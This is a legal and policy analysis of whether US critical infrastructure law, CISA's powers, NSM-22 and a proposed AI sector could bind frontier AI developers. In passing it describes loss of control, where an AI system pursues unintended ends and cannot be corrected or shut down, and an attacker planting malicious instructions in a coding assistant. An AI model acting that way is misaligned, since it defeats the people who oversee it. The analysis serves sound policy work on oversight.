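# Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity authorities as tools for AI risk in the United States

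## What critical infrastructure law is and what it would be asked to do about AI

Critical infrastructure law in the United States consists of the statutes, presidential directives and agency rules that the federal government uses to try to keep essential systems working, such as the power grid, water supplies, banks, telephone networks and hospitals. Much of it took shape after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The main civilian body is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Other departments look after particular industries, and a few agencies, such as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), can issue binding orders to some companies.

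Critical infrastructure law is attractive for AI policy because its agencies already exist and deal with cybersecurity, so using them might spare Congress from writing a new act. That depends on whether any of the agencies' existing powers can legally bind an unwilling frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### What the 2001 definition covers

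The standard definition of critical infrastructure comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, a part of the USA PATRIOT Act now codified in the U.S. Code as *Critical infrastructures protection*. It covers systems and assets, "physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Because the definition includes virtual systems and assets, software can qualify as well as buildings and cables.

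The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, describes this language in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) as centered on assets and on the consequences of losing them. An official who applies it to a power station pictures the station dark and asks who suffers. The same exercise catches one AI harm well: if hospitals or banks came to depend on a single model, an outage could hurt the country. But the severe risks that people usually have in mind when they talk about frontier AI are of other kinds:

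- Misuse for attacks. Someone uses a model to find flaws in software and break into networks, or to get help with a biological weapon.
- Theft of model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and for practical purposes they are the model. A thief who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- Loss of control. A system pursues ends that its developer did not intend, and people cannot reliably correct it or shut it down.

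None of these begins with the loss of the model. After a theft the developer still has its own copy, so the asset has suffered neither incapacity nor destruction. If an attacker misuses a model to enter an electric utility's network, for example, the definition may well cover the utility. That gives federal agencies a reason to deal with the utility but no power over the developer. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, approached AI from the operators' side in September 2026, when he urged chief executives to monitor AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in critical infrastructure.

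The executive branch has sometimes used broader language. Soon after its founding, CISA listed 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water or electricity, and counted their "corruption, or dysfunction" as harms alongside disruption. President Biden used "disruption or malfunction" in a 2024 memorandum. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might count as a malfunction, but a model that competently answers an attacker's questions would not. Officials use these phrases to set their own priorities, and the phrases do not amend the statute.

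Federal law has previously addressed the harm that a stolen asset can do. Congress set up a separate program to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical plants, and CISA ran it until Congress let it lapse in July 2023. That program is probably the nearest precedent for protecting model weights, and it required its own act of Congress.

The definition also doesn't name any companies. DHS tried to determine on its own what the definition covered, and its inspector general reported in 2006 that the department's database had grown from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks. In 2007 Congress ordered quality controls and a shorter classified list. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some of the officials and companies it was meant for told government auditors that it was of little use. The 2001 section imposes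 no duties or penalties on companies, so meeting the definition would not by itself give an AI developer any new legal obligations.

### The sectors and the presidents who choose them

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, which are groups of industries that presidents choose by directive. Each sector has a sector risk management agency, the federal department that coordinates with the industry and is supposed to know its risks.

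| Lead department or agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; Commercial Facilities; Communications; Critical Manufacturing; Dams; Emergency Services; Information Technology; Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government Facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation Systems |
| Defense | Defense Industrial Base |
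| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial Services |
| Agriculture | Food and Agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health Care and Public Health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and Wastewater Systems |

President Clinton began the series of directives in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which told agencies to work with industry to remove serious weaknesses in the systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". After the 2001 attacks the emphasis moved to terrorism, and in December 2003 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, which ordered agencies to identify and protect the most important assets. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 weakened the case for preparing mainly against terrorists. In February 2013 President Obama therefore issued Presidential Policy Directive 21, which aimed at resilience against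 "all hazards", including storms and equipment failures, and established the present 16 sectors. President Biden replaced it on April 30, 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (White House, 2024). He kept the 16 sectors, made the director of CISA the National Coordinator for all of them, and called for a list of "systemically important entities", organizations whose failure could cause damage across the country. In an explanation with the same title, CISA listed advances in AI among the reasons for the update.

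President Trump then put NSM-22 under review. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), signed on March 18, 2025, gave his national security adviser 90 days to publish a National Resilience Strategy and 180 days to recommend which infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, to revise, rescind or replace. The strategy came out on June 24, 2026, a year late, according to IANS in *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) abandons the all-hazards approach and promises simpler governance across the sectors, with fewer advisory bodies and clearer roles. It does not mention NSM-22 by name. It favors realistic risk assessments over "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", a phrase that opponents of AI rules could easily quote against anyone who warned about loss of control of AI.

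NSM-22 appears to remain in force, as no public replacement had surfaced by early December 2026. Its status is less certain than a statute's because a president can change a national security memorandum without publishing the change. Infrastructure policy is also still changing. In late November, the White House announced a new effort to modernize federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Readers who plan to rely on NSM-22 may want to check its status first.

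### Why the system runs on partnership

Private companies own and operate much of the infrastructure in question and know its weak points better than any official does, so the government needs them to share what they know. A company that expects disclosure to bring extra costs or a penalty has a reason to keep quiet. Successive administrations therefore offered companies threat intelligence, analysis of national risks that few of them could do alone, and a chance to meet officials outside a regulatory setting in exchange for their information. Clinton told agencies in 1998 to avoid increasing regulation as far as feasible, and Congress adopted the exchange as policy in the 2001 act, which called for a "public-private partnership".

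It is hard to tell how well the bargain has worked. The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies. One from 2013 found strong and active communities in fewer than half of the 16 sectors. Another from 2011 found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis mattered most in deciding what it spent on reducing risk. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the sector risk management agencies in 2023, only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts were working. The partnership also lost some of its legal support in March 2025, when DHS ended the arrangement that let companies and officials confer in confidence.

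Biden concluded that voluntary measures had not done enough and that minimum requirements were necessary, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in *CISA in the Driver’s Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*. He had also asked Congress to expand the government's statutory powers over infrastructure security, which he would have had little reason to do if he could have created those powers by memorandum.

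An academic survey that the Congressional Research Service cites found that collaboration suits risks whose harm stays with the company that runs them. Most developed countries add legal mandates where an accident could be catastrophic for everyone else, as with reactor meltdowns, gas pipeline explosions and airliner crashes. Severe AI risks look much more like this second group, where partnership alone is likely to fall short. If a model helped to create a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, the victims would mostly be people outside the company that trained the model. Theft of model weights is a partial exception, because weights are valuable and developers have their own reasons to guard them. But a developer's loss from a theft could be far smaller than the public's, and a company that follows its own cost-benefit analysis will base its security spending on its own potential loss.

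### Coordinators and regulators

The titles "National Coordinator" and "sector risk management agency" can mislead by suggesting authority over an industry. Congress defined a sector risk management agency in the U.S. Code as a department that contributes expertise on a sector and is responsible for "leading, facilitating, or supporting programs" in it. That definition does not give the department power to make rules, inspect plants or fine anyone. Some of these departments do regulate, but under other statutes.

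CISA also has limited power to compel. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, its director gives infrastructure owners technical help "upon request" and coordinates a national effort against risks. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees the agency, may "recommend measures" of protection. Congress specified in 2018 that nothing in the act creating CISA gives the Secretary new regulatory or enforcement authority. The agency's limited compulsory powers come from other laws.

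An agency can compel a private company to act only if a statute gives it the power. The statute, or a rule under it, must define which companies it covers clearly enough that each can tell whether it is included. It must also state their duty precisely enough to determine whether a company has violated it. Violations must have consequences, such as a fine, the loss of a license or a court order enforced by punishment for contempt.

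Nuclear power has all of these. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company may not operate a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The license brings extensive safety and reporting duties, many of which date from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the commission can fine an operator or suspend its license. DHS is the sector risk management agency for the same plants. It can convene and advise their owners, but the power to shut a reactor down belongs to the commission.

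A presidential directive does not fill the gap. President Biden addressed NSM-22 to the vice president, cabinet secretaries and other federal officials, whom he could instruct. His instructions can reach a company only if one of those officials already holds a power from Congress and uses it. The Supreme Court settled the underlying point in 1952, when it held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The law firm Crowell & Moring told infrastructure companies in *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025) that they would have new obligations to consider under NSM-22, but this is true only indirectly, through officials' use of powers they already have.

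### Four requirements as a test

The four requirements below cover most of what a government might want to require of a frontier AI developer in response to misuse, theft and loss of control, and they serve as the test for every legal route. A route passes only if it would work on an unwilling company, because many developers might agree to some of the requirements voluntarily. The details are illustrative, but the 72 hours in the first requirement is the period that the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) set for reporting serious cyber incidents.

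1. Incident reports: the developer informs a federal agency within 72 hours of discovering that someone has stolen model weights, or that one of its models has caused serious harm.
2. A security baseline: the developer stores its weights in encrypted form, limits the number of employees who can copy them, and lets an outside auditor check both every year.
3. Testing before release: the developer gives government evaluators access to a new model 30 days before the public gets it, so that they can measure how far it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
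4. An order to stop: a federal official can direct the developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model within 24 hours, and the developer must obey while it appeals.

Infrastructure law already includes measures much like the first two. For instance, after a ransomware attack in 2021, TSA ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Testing before release is less familiar, because infrastructure agencies mostly deal with systems already in service and have little practice examining a product before its maker sells it.

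An order to shut a system down conflicts with the general aim of critical infrastructure law. Congress declared in the 2001 act that disruptions of critical infrastructure should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable", and most of the laws and programs created since then exist to keep things running or to get them running again. An official who took a widely used AI model offline would be causing a disruption on purpose. Congress can authorize deliberate shutdowns when it thinks a running system may be more dangerous than a stopped one, as it did in reactor licensing, but that authority comes from a statute about reactors.

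## Whether a frontier AI developer already belongs to a critical infrastructure sector

An official who wanted to use infrastructure law on a frontier AI developer would probably first ask whether the company already belongs to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. NSM-22 does not settle this, because it names each sector and its lead agency but does not describe the companies in it. It could be read as leaving AI developers out, since no sector names them, or as including them in the information technology sector, since they write software and sell it as a service. The official descriptions of that sector support the second reading. The classification matters less than one might expect, because belonging to a sector carries very few legal duties.

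### The case that developers are outside

None of the 16 sector names mentions AI. In 2023 a council of 30 federal departments and agencies reviewed the list, considered new sectors, and agreed on recommendations. These went to President Biden late that year, about a year after ChatGPT's release. According to CISA's explanation of the White House memorandum NSM-22, the sectors it lists reflect that review. But CISA did not disclose whether the council discussed AI, and officials who thought an existing sector already covered AI would also have had no reason to create a new one.

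The *Information Technology Sector-Specific Plan* (2016), which industry representatives and DHS officials wrote together, gives this view some support. The technology trends it describes as affecting the sector include cloud computing, mobile devices, wearable devices and 3-D printing, but not AI.

Some people who have worked in the system also talk as though developers were still outside it. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security who worked on infrastructure risk, commented in August 2026 on a proposal for a separate AI sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he expects at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, through either a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. His prediction implies that they do not count yet. But Hayden was talking about models,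 and a company can belong to a sector whether or not its best-known product is critical infrastructure.

### The case that they are inside

CISA defines the information technology sector by what its members do. Its short fact sheet, *Introduction to the Information Technology Sector Risk Management Agency*, describes the sector's functions as those that "produce and provide hardware, software, and IT systems and services". They cover every stage of making these products, including research and development, distribution, upgrades and maintenance. A frontier AI developer does research, turns the results into software, sells access to it and releases new versions. By this description, it is almost certainly an information technology company.

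The 2016 plan is more specific. It divides the sector's work into six critical functions:

1. Making and supplying IT products and services.
2. Detecting incidents and responding to them.
3. Running the domain name system, which turns a web address into the number of a computer.
4. Confirming who users are, along with related trust services.
5. Offering content, information and communications over the Internet.
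6. Routing Internet traffic and connecting users to the network.

The first function fits a developer that sells model access to businesses, and the fifth fits a public chatbot. The plan also lists software companies, e-mail providers and system integrators as members of the sector's coordinating council, a private body through which the industry talks to the government.

A developer that did not want to be included could cite a narrower sentence, which describes all six functions as "required to maintain or reconstitute networks" and their associated services. It could argue that the Internet needs routing and domain names but ran for decades without large language models. That argument would also exclude much of the ordinary software industry, which the plan plainly includes. The plan's age is a stronger objection. It was supposed to guide the sector for four years, yet CISA still offered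 it on its *Information Technology Sector* web page in May 2025, and the fact sheet lists eight critical functions while the plan lists six. There may be a newer plan that is not public. CISA gave Congress's auditor an updated plan for the communications sector in September 2025 but does not appear to have put it online.

Even if developers belong to the sector, its planners were mostly thinking about other dangers. For IT products, they worried most about a supply chain attack that left customers with an untrustworthy product. Secretly altering a model's weights before release would cause that kind of harm, and the planners' remedies included a product recall by the company itself. For online content services, they worried about an accident that shut down electronic commerce, and rated its likelihood as negligible. Neither scenario resembles a thief copying a model, or a model working as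 designed for a customer who is planning an attack.

The plan also includes small and medium-sized businesses in the sector. Most of them could fail without any national effect, so a company can belong to the sector without its systems meeting the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure. An official would still have to show that a particular model or data center meets that definition.

### One company, several sectors

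A single developer's activities can fall within more than one sector. The table uses a hypothetical company that trains frontier models, sells access to them, runs its own data centers and works for the armed forces.

| Activity | Most likely sector | Lead department | Main weakness in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Information Technology | Homeland Security | An unreleased model serves no customers |
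| Selling model access and a public chatbot | Information Technology | Homeland Security | The sector's functions predate such products |
| Running data centers | Information Technology and Communications | Homeland Security | No sector covers data centers as such |
| Supplying models to the military | Defense Industrial Base | Defense | The sector may cover only the defense work |

Training fits the sector's description well because it is research and development, but it fits the statutory definition badly. A failed training run would lose the company money and time but wouldn't take away anything the public was already using. Yet a thief could steal the weights during training, and an official worried about loss of control might want to halt the run.

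Once a model is on sale, customers may come to depend on it, which strengthens the argument that an outage would hurt the country. But a developer does not join its customers' sector by supplying them. If its model helps a hospital schedule surgery, that does not make the developer part of the health care sector, although the hospital may have its own duties regarding the software it buys.

A frontier AI developer's data centers are the part of its business with the strongest case for critical infrastructure status, because losing them can do immediate damage. *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), testimony by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies to a House subcommittee, describes an October 2025 fault at Amazon Web Services that disrupted payment apps, an airline, telephone companies and banks. The fault lasted less than a day and may have cost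 the world economy billions of dollars. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf region, and one strike cut off transportation, food delivery and financial services for millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. These were general cloud facilities, and losing a data center used only to train models would not cause the same disruption.

AI data centers had no sector of their own as of June 2026, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank, that recommends creating one. The report concludes that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing their risks or leading a response to an attack. That seems too strong, because the Foundation for Defense of Democracies places data centers partly in information technology and partly in communications, and DHS leads both sectors through CISA. The report's complaint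 that nobody coordinates the power, water and computing risks of a single site is better supported, since three different departments or agencies lead those sectors. The report also says lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements, but under NSM-22 they are to develop requirements only "consistent with their authorities".

The answer for a particular site could depend on who owns the data center and who generates its power. If the developer rents computing capacity from a cloud provider, the provider owns and operates the data center, and federal officials would normally deal with the provider about its physical security. If the developer builds its own gas turbines, it may also own energy assets, for which the Department of Energy is the lead agency. Buying electricity from a utility does not have this effect. Belonging partly to the communications sector does not make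 the company subject to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates many telephone and broadcasting businesses under its own statutes. A data center operator would be subject to the commission only if it offered a service covered by one of those statutes.

A developer that supplies models for military use could reasonably count as part of the defense industrial base, the sector overseen by the Defense Department that includes companies that design, produce and support what the armed forces use. Under NSM-22, the department also leads the assessment of risks to "Defense Critical Infrastructure", which includes privately owned networks and facilities that are essential to military operations. A data center that ran models for commanders in the field might qualify. Any binding duties would come from the developer's contract or from a statute, and a developer could avoid the contractual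 duties by refusing defense work.

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies and told the agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This suggests that he considers the models worth protecting. But an instruction to protect a company's assets is not a sector designation, and it gives the agencies no power over a company that declines their help.

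### The lists of especially important companies

Because sectors are so broad, the government has also tried to identify the companies and systems that matter most. For example, section 9 of President Obama's Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to list infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects", and required annual updates. DHS was to notify owners and operators confidentially, explain its reasons and let them ask for reconsideration.

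Section 9 contains an exception that matters a great deal for AI. The Secretary may not identify "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". The order does not define these terms, so their application to a frontier AI developer takes some guesswork:

- A chatbot for the public looks like a consumer service, and the exception would keep it off the list.
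- A model that businesses install on their own computers looks like a commercial product, with the same result.
- Access to a model that runs on the developer's computers is harder to classify when the customer is a business. The exception names commercial products and consumer services but not commercial services, which leaves room to argue that the Secretary could list it.
- A data center is a facility and not a product for sale, so the exception probably does not protect it.

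The exception limits only what the Secretary may put on the section 9 list, and removes nothing from the information technology sector or the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. If anything, it supports the view that developers are already covered, because IT products would not have needed an exemption if they could never have qualified.

NSM-22 replaced this list with one of Systemically Important Entities. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, traces the idea back to section 9 and to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which coined the phrase "Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure". Three differences could make it easier to include an AI developer on the new list. The new list names organizations, whereas section 9 identified infrastructure. The test is whether "disruption or malfunction" of the infrastructure they control could have severe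 effects that cascade across the country, so the cause need not be a cyber incident. The passage that creates the list has no exception for IT products.

The old exception may still have some force, however, because President Biden did not repeal Executive Order 13636 when he issued NSM-22. He provided that the new list would satisfy the order's requirement to keep the section 9 list. A company could argue that a single list serving both purposes has to respect the limits of both documents. DHS could answer that it is acting under NSM-22, which has no such limit. A company has no obvious way to get a ruling, since the order creates no rights it could enforce in court and listing by itself imposes no penalty to challenge.

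There appears to be no public record of an AI developer on either list. This is weak evidence that none is listed, because DHS notified section 9 companies in confidence and the White House decided not to publish the newer list. Google and Microsoft could plausibly be listed because of their large cloud businesses, so their inclusion would be weak evidence of how DHS regards their AI models. The inclusion of a company that only develops AI would be stronger evidence.

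It is also unclear whether anyone still maintains the lists. CISA announced in 2024 that it had begun identifying Systemically Important Entities, and the orders behind both lists appear to remain in force, but the agency may lack the staff to do the work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Congress in April 2026 that CISA had put its own vacancy rate at 40 percent in key mission areas, and that the 2027 budget proposal would halve spending on its risk management work. An annual review of the country's most important companies could quietly lapse under those conditions.

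Being listed mostly helps a company. Obama gave section 9 companies priority when their employees applied for the security clearances needed to see classified warnings. In 2017 President Trump told agencies to look for ways to support the same companies' cybersecurity. Under NSM-22, federal agencies use the newer list to guide where they send help, and regulators are to "consider" it when they apply their own requirements. This could make a regulator stricter with a listed bank or utility. It has much less effect in information technology, which has no general security regulator, and the 2013 order gives agencies no additional authority to regulate (section 12).

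### What membership brings

Ordinary members of a sector get more modest help of the same kind. CISA's fact sheet for information technology companies lists training courses, security guides, working groups and an industry center for sharing threat information. Johnson reports that designation as critical infrastructure can also bring free help with incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. An AI developer trying to protect its weights from foreign intelligence services might value that threat intelligence highly.

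The offer has become less attractive since early 2025. After DHS suspended the legal arrangement for confidential meetings, industry leaders canceled meetings and withheld the findings of a cyber working group, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The foundation also cited press reports that CISA had cut the staff of its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which deals with outside partners, by as much as 95 percent. A task force on technology supply chains that CISA ran with the information technology and communications industries expired in January 2026. In July, DHS proposed a replacement for the meeting arrangement (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). A better forum would make it easier for developers to talk to officials but would not require them to.

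A developer could legally decline every service and stay out of the coordinating council. The government therefore cannot use sector membership to make an unwilling company meet a security baseline, submit a model for testing or stop a training run. Incident reporting is the only requirement for which membership may matter, because CIRCIA's duty to report applies only to companies that are in a critical infrastructure sector and covered by CISA's rule. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason to argue that it belongs to no sector.

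## What designating AI as a new sector would and would not do

Being in the information technology sector places few duties on AI developers, so an official might next try to make AI its own sector. Two policy groups proposed versions of this in mid-2026. The President could designate the sector without Congress, and a designation would probably bring AI companies more federal help and attention. It would not give any agency new power to command them, and it would probably change their legal duties only modestly, in incident reporting.

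### Who can create a sector

The President decides whether to designate AI as a new sector, under a procedure Congress set in 2021 that is now the *Sector Risk Management Agencies* section of the U.S. Code. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security, together with the director of CISA and the heads of the lead agencies, evaluates the list of sectors and recommends any changes. The President then has 180 days to review the recommendation and revise the list "as appropriate". He must also send Congress a report explaining why he accepted or rejected the advice, and publish any designation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The section does not require consent from Congress or the affected companies, and it does not clearly stop a president from acting before receiving a recommendation.

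Agreement within the executive branch may be harder to get. Under the White House memorandum NSM-22, the Secretary prepares recommendations in coordination with the other lead agencies. A council of senior officials from those agencies works by consensus, and disputes it cannot settle go to the National Security Council. Earlier secretaries had more discretion. One created the critical manufacturing sector in 2008, and another made election infrastructure a subsector, a smaller category within a sector, in 2017.

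Changes to the list are common. In its first report to the President under the new procedure, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least 12 changes since 1996. At least six of them also moved lead roles between agencies.

That report is dated November 12, 2021, so the next five-year evaluation would have been due by November 2026. There was no public sign of one by early December. The department could argue that the 2023 interagency review counts as one, which would move the deadline to 2028.

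### The two proposals of 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote for the nonprofit in August 2026, makes the broader proposal. It defines the AI sector as the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. The sector would have four parts:

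- "Brains": the models themselves, including their weights, along with specialized software and the systems that developers use to evaluate and align models.
- "Brawn": data centers and the hardware that runs AI workloads.
- "Building blocks": the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the supply chain behind them.
- "Benefit delivery": the platforms that serve models to customers.

A frontier AI developer would clearly fall under the first part and usually under the fourth.

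The group asks the President to designate the sector in a national security memorandum and assign it a lead agency. That agency would work with companies on security standards and help coordinate existing powers, financing and faster permits for construction. The memorandum would also direct officials to identify the most important AI companies, and intelligence agencies to assess threats to the sector and share what they can with industry.

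The group asks that Congress give the executive branch authority to set security baselines and that Congress fund security research, since a memorandum can do neither. It also suggests that Congress direct CISA to form a task force to audit AI data centers and work with companies on "enforceable security standards".

The report does not name a lead agency, but Maksimov argued for CISA in an interview with Johnson. She cited its statutory mission, its experience with eight other sectors, and its practice in handling problems that cross industries. She expects AI to spread through finance, energy and government services, and wants a lead agency that can already coordinate across them.

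The American Security Project made a narrower proposal two months earlier. It would make AI data centers the 17th sector, under CISA, set federal baselines for their physical and cyber security, and give the agency more money and staff. A separate body would coordinate the water and power supplies the sites depend on. The think tank's main concern is "continuity of compute", meaning that data centers keep running through attacks and failures. It estimates that closing the gaps in their defenses would cost at least another $2 billion by 2030.

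The difference in scope matters to anyone who wants to bind frontier AI developers. The data center proposal would cover a developer that runs its own sites but could miss one that rents all its computing power from a cloud company. It would also leave out most concerns about the models themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition covers both kinds of developer.

### CISA's four tests applied to AI

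CISA's 2021 report for the department lists five questions for judging a proposed sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses them into four tests by merging the first two. CISA says officials should recommend designation if every answer is yes, but warns that the exercise is not "a fixed algorithm".

A new sector must be a "logical collection of assets, systems, or networks" that serves a common function. AI developers, data centers and delivery platforms plausibly qualify, because together they supply AI services. Chip plants fit less well, because they make goods, as companies in the critical manufacturing sector do, and some of the most important plants are in East Asia, where a US agency has little reach. The definition's "primary purpose" wording is also hard to apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have large businesses outside AI. Since the definition covers facilities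 as well as organizations, the sector could include only these companies' AI data centers, but someone would have to decide which facilities count in each company. A sector made up only of frontier AI developers would be easier to defend.

**Debilitating disruption.** CISA asks whether disruptions "could" have debilitating effects, which is a fairly low bar. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies partly on usage figures, such as a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees reported using AI applications at least several times a week. Frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, because many office workers could manage for a day without a chatbot. The group also notes that banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, but those systems mostly predate today's frontier models.

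Its argument about concentration is better. Many products run on models from a few companies, so a single flaw could spread widely. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. The attacker tampered with the product, not the underlying model, but a compromised model could reach users just as quickly. AI probably passes this test, at least for models already in wide use.

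CISA's **governance gap** test asks whether the sector faces risks that existing policies and institutions do not fully address. The group names several, including poisoned training data, theft of weights, and distillation, in which a rival queries a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. AI passes this test easily. But much of the gap is a lack of authority, since no regulator oversees these risks the way the Federal Communications Commission oversees satellite communications. Designation would provide a coordinator but would not supply that authority.

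CISA wants a new sector to benefit clearly from the kind of voluntary partnership that sectors provide. There is some evidence that companies need this. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that cuts at CISA had left companies unsure with whom to share threat intelligence. A designated lead agency might help with that.

But an industry can also organize without being designated a sector. Space has never been a sector, yet Visner (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, described a watch center that his organization set up in Colorado Springs in 2023 to monitor threats to space systems. A few frontier AI developers could presumably do something similar among themselves. The government may not need a new sector to include them either. According to Matt Hayden, the former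 homeland security official, the department's new meeting arrangement, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. AI's case is less certain on this test than on the other three.

### What happened to elections, space and the bioeconomy

Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson made the most recent addition, election infrastructure, in January 2017, two weeks before leaving office and after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Johnson said that the designation meant no federal takeover or regulation, but state officials, who run elections, feared that the federal government would encroach on their authority. The National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation that February.

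He was right about the law. The designation gave his department no power to set rules for voting machines or to inspect election offices. The states gained federal help, including a center for sharing threat information, and many of them came to value it. But the designation did not guarantee that help would continue, and CISA stopped funding the center in early 2025.

This precedent suggests that the government can designate AI over the industry's objections, and that a developer could ignore the designation if it did not want the help.

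In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security recommended evaluating space and the bioeconomy, meaning industries based on biology and biotechnology, as possible sectors. A successor group to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission argued for space in 2023, citing attacks on satellites and other sectors' reliance on them. President Biden added neither when he issued NSM-22 in April 2024. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the risks to the bioeconomy were "not unique enough".

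The group argues that AI avoids both problems because its threats are distinctive and no existing regulator covers them. The claim that the threats are distinctive is fairly convincing. Distillation and the theft of model weights have no close parallel in most sectors, so AI has a stronger case for designation than the bioeconomy did.

The second half does not really address the officials' objection that space was spread across other sectors. Maksimov's own case for CISA depends on AI spreading in the same way, so an official who found that objection persuasive in 2024 would have good reason to apply it to AI.

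### Objections and the administration's views

Hayden, who took part in the effort to create a space sector, told Johnson that it was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". He predicts a similar dispute over which agency would lead an AI sector, because every department has to agree on the choice. The Commerce and Treasury departments have played larger roles than CISA in the Trump administration's AI policy.

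CISA would enter that contest in a weak position. It has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Axios reported in May that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer and did not get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, although other agencies did. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House had then left CISA out of the task force. The agency was preparing to fill hundreds of vacancies in September, so its staffing may improve, but new staff would not give it a larger role in AI policy unless the White House wanted that.

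Other industries could also demand equal treatment. Hayden noted that space and cloud computing companies have made similar arguments for designation. Agencies use the list to decide where to spend limited resources, so each addition makes being on it slightly less valuable. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management center, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also warned against simply adding another sector and telling it to work like the existing 16, which he described as "all over the place".

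If the goal is to bind developers, the most important objection to designation is that people may mistake protecting AI for controlling it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* that AI should not depend solely on voluntary corporate measures. Yet designation by itself would place AI in a system that runs mainly on voluntary cooperation. A developer might welcome threat intelligence and faster building permits that came without inspections, and officials might treat the designation as proof that they had dealt with AI risk.

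The administration has shown little interest in a new sector. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in 2026 that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and gave data centers and communications as examples. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he described AI itself as derived from that infrastructure. His view is compatible with the American Security Project's proposal, but much less so with a sector built around models and their developers.

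Andersen has doubts about the sector system too. He wants CISA to concentrate on the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage. According to CyberScoop, he said in March that working relationships should determine which agency takes the lead and that the government should not stick rigidly to formal designations.

A new director could take a different position. President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, whose Senate hearing was scheduled for November 19. But the White House seems unlikely to favor anything resembling regulation. In October, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

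### Which powers designation adds

The table applies the four requirements to a developer that refuses to cooperate.

| Requirement | What designation would add | What would still need an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A clearer basis for applying CIRCIA to AI companies | Reports of serious harm that involves no cyber incident |
| A security baseline | A lead agency that can recommend standards | Power to make the standards binding, inspect and fine |
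| Testing before release | A forum where developers can offer access | Power to demand access to a model |
| An order to stop | Nothing | Power to halt training or withdraw a model |

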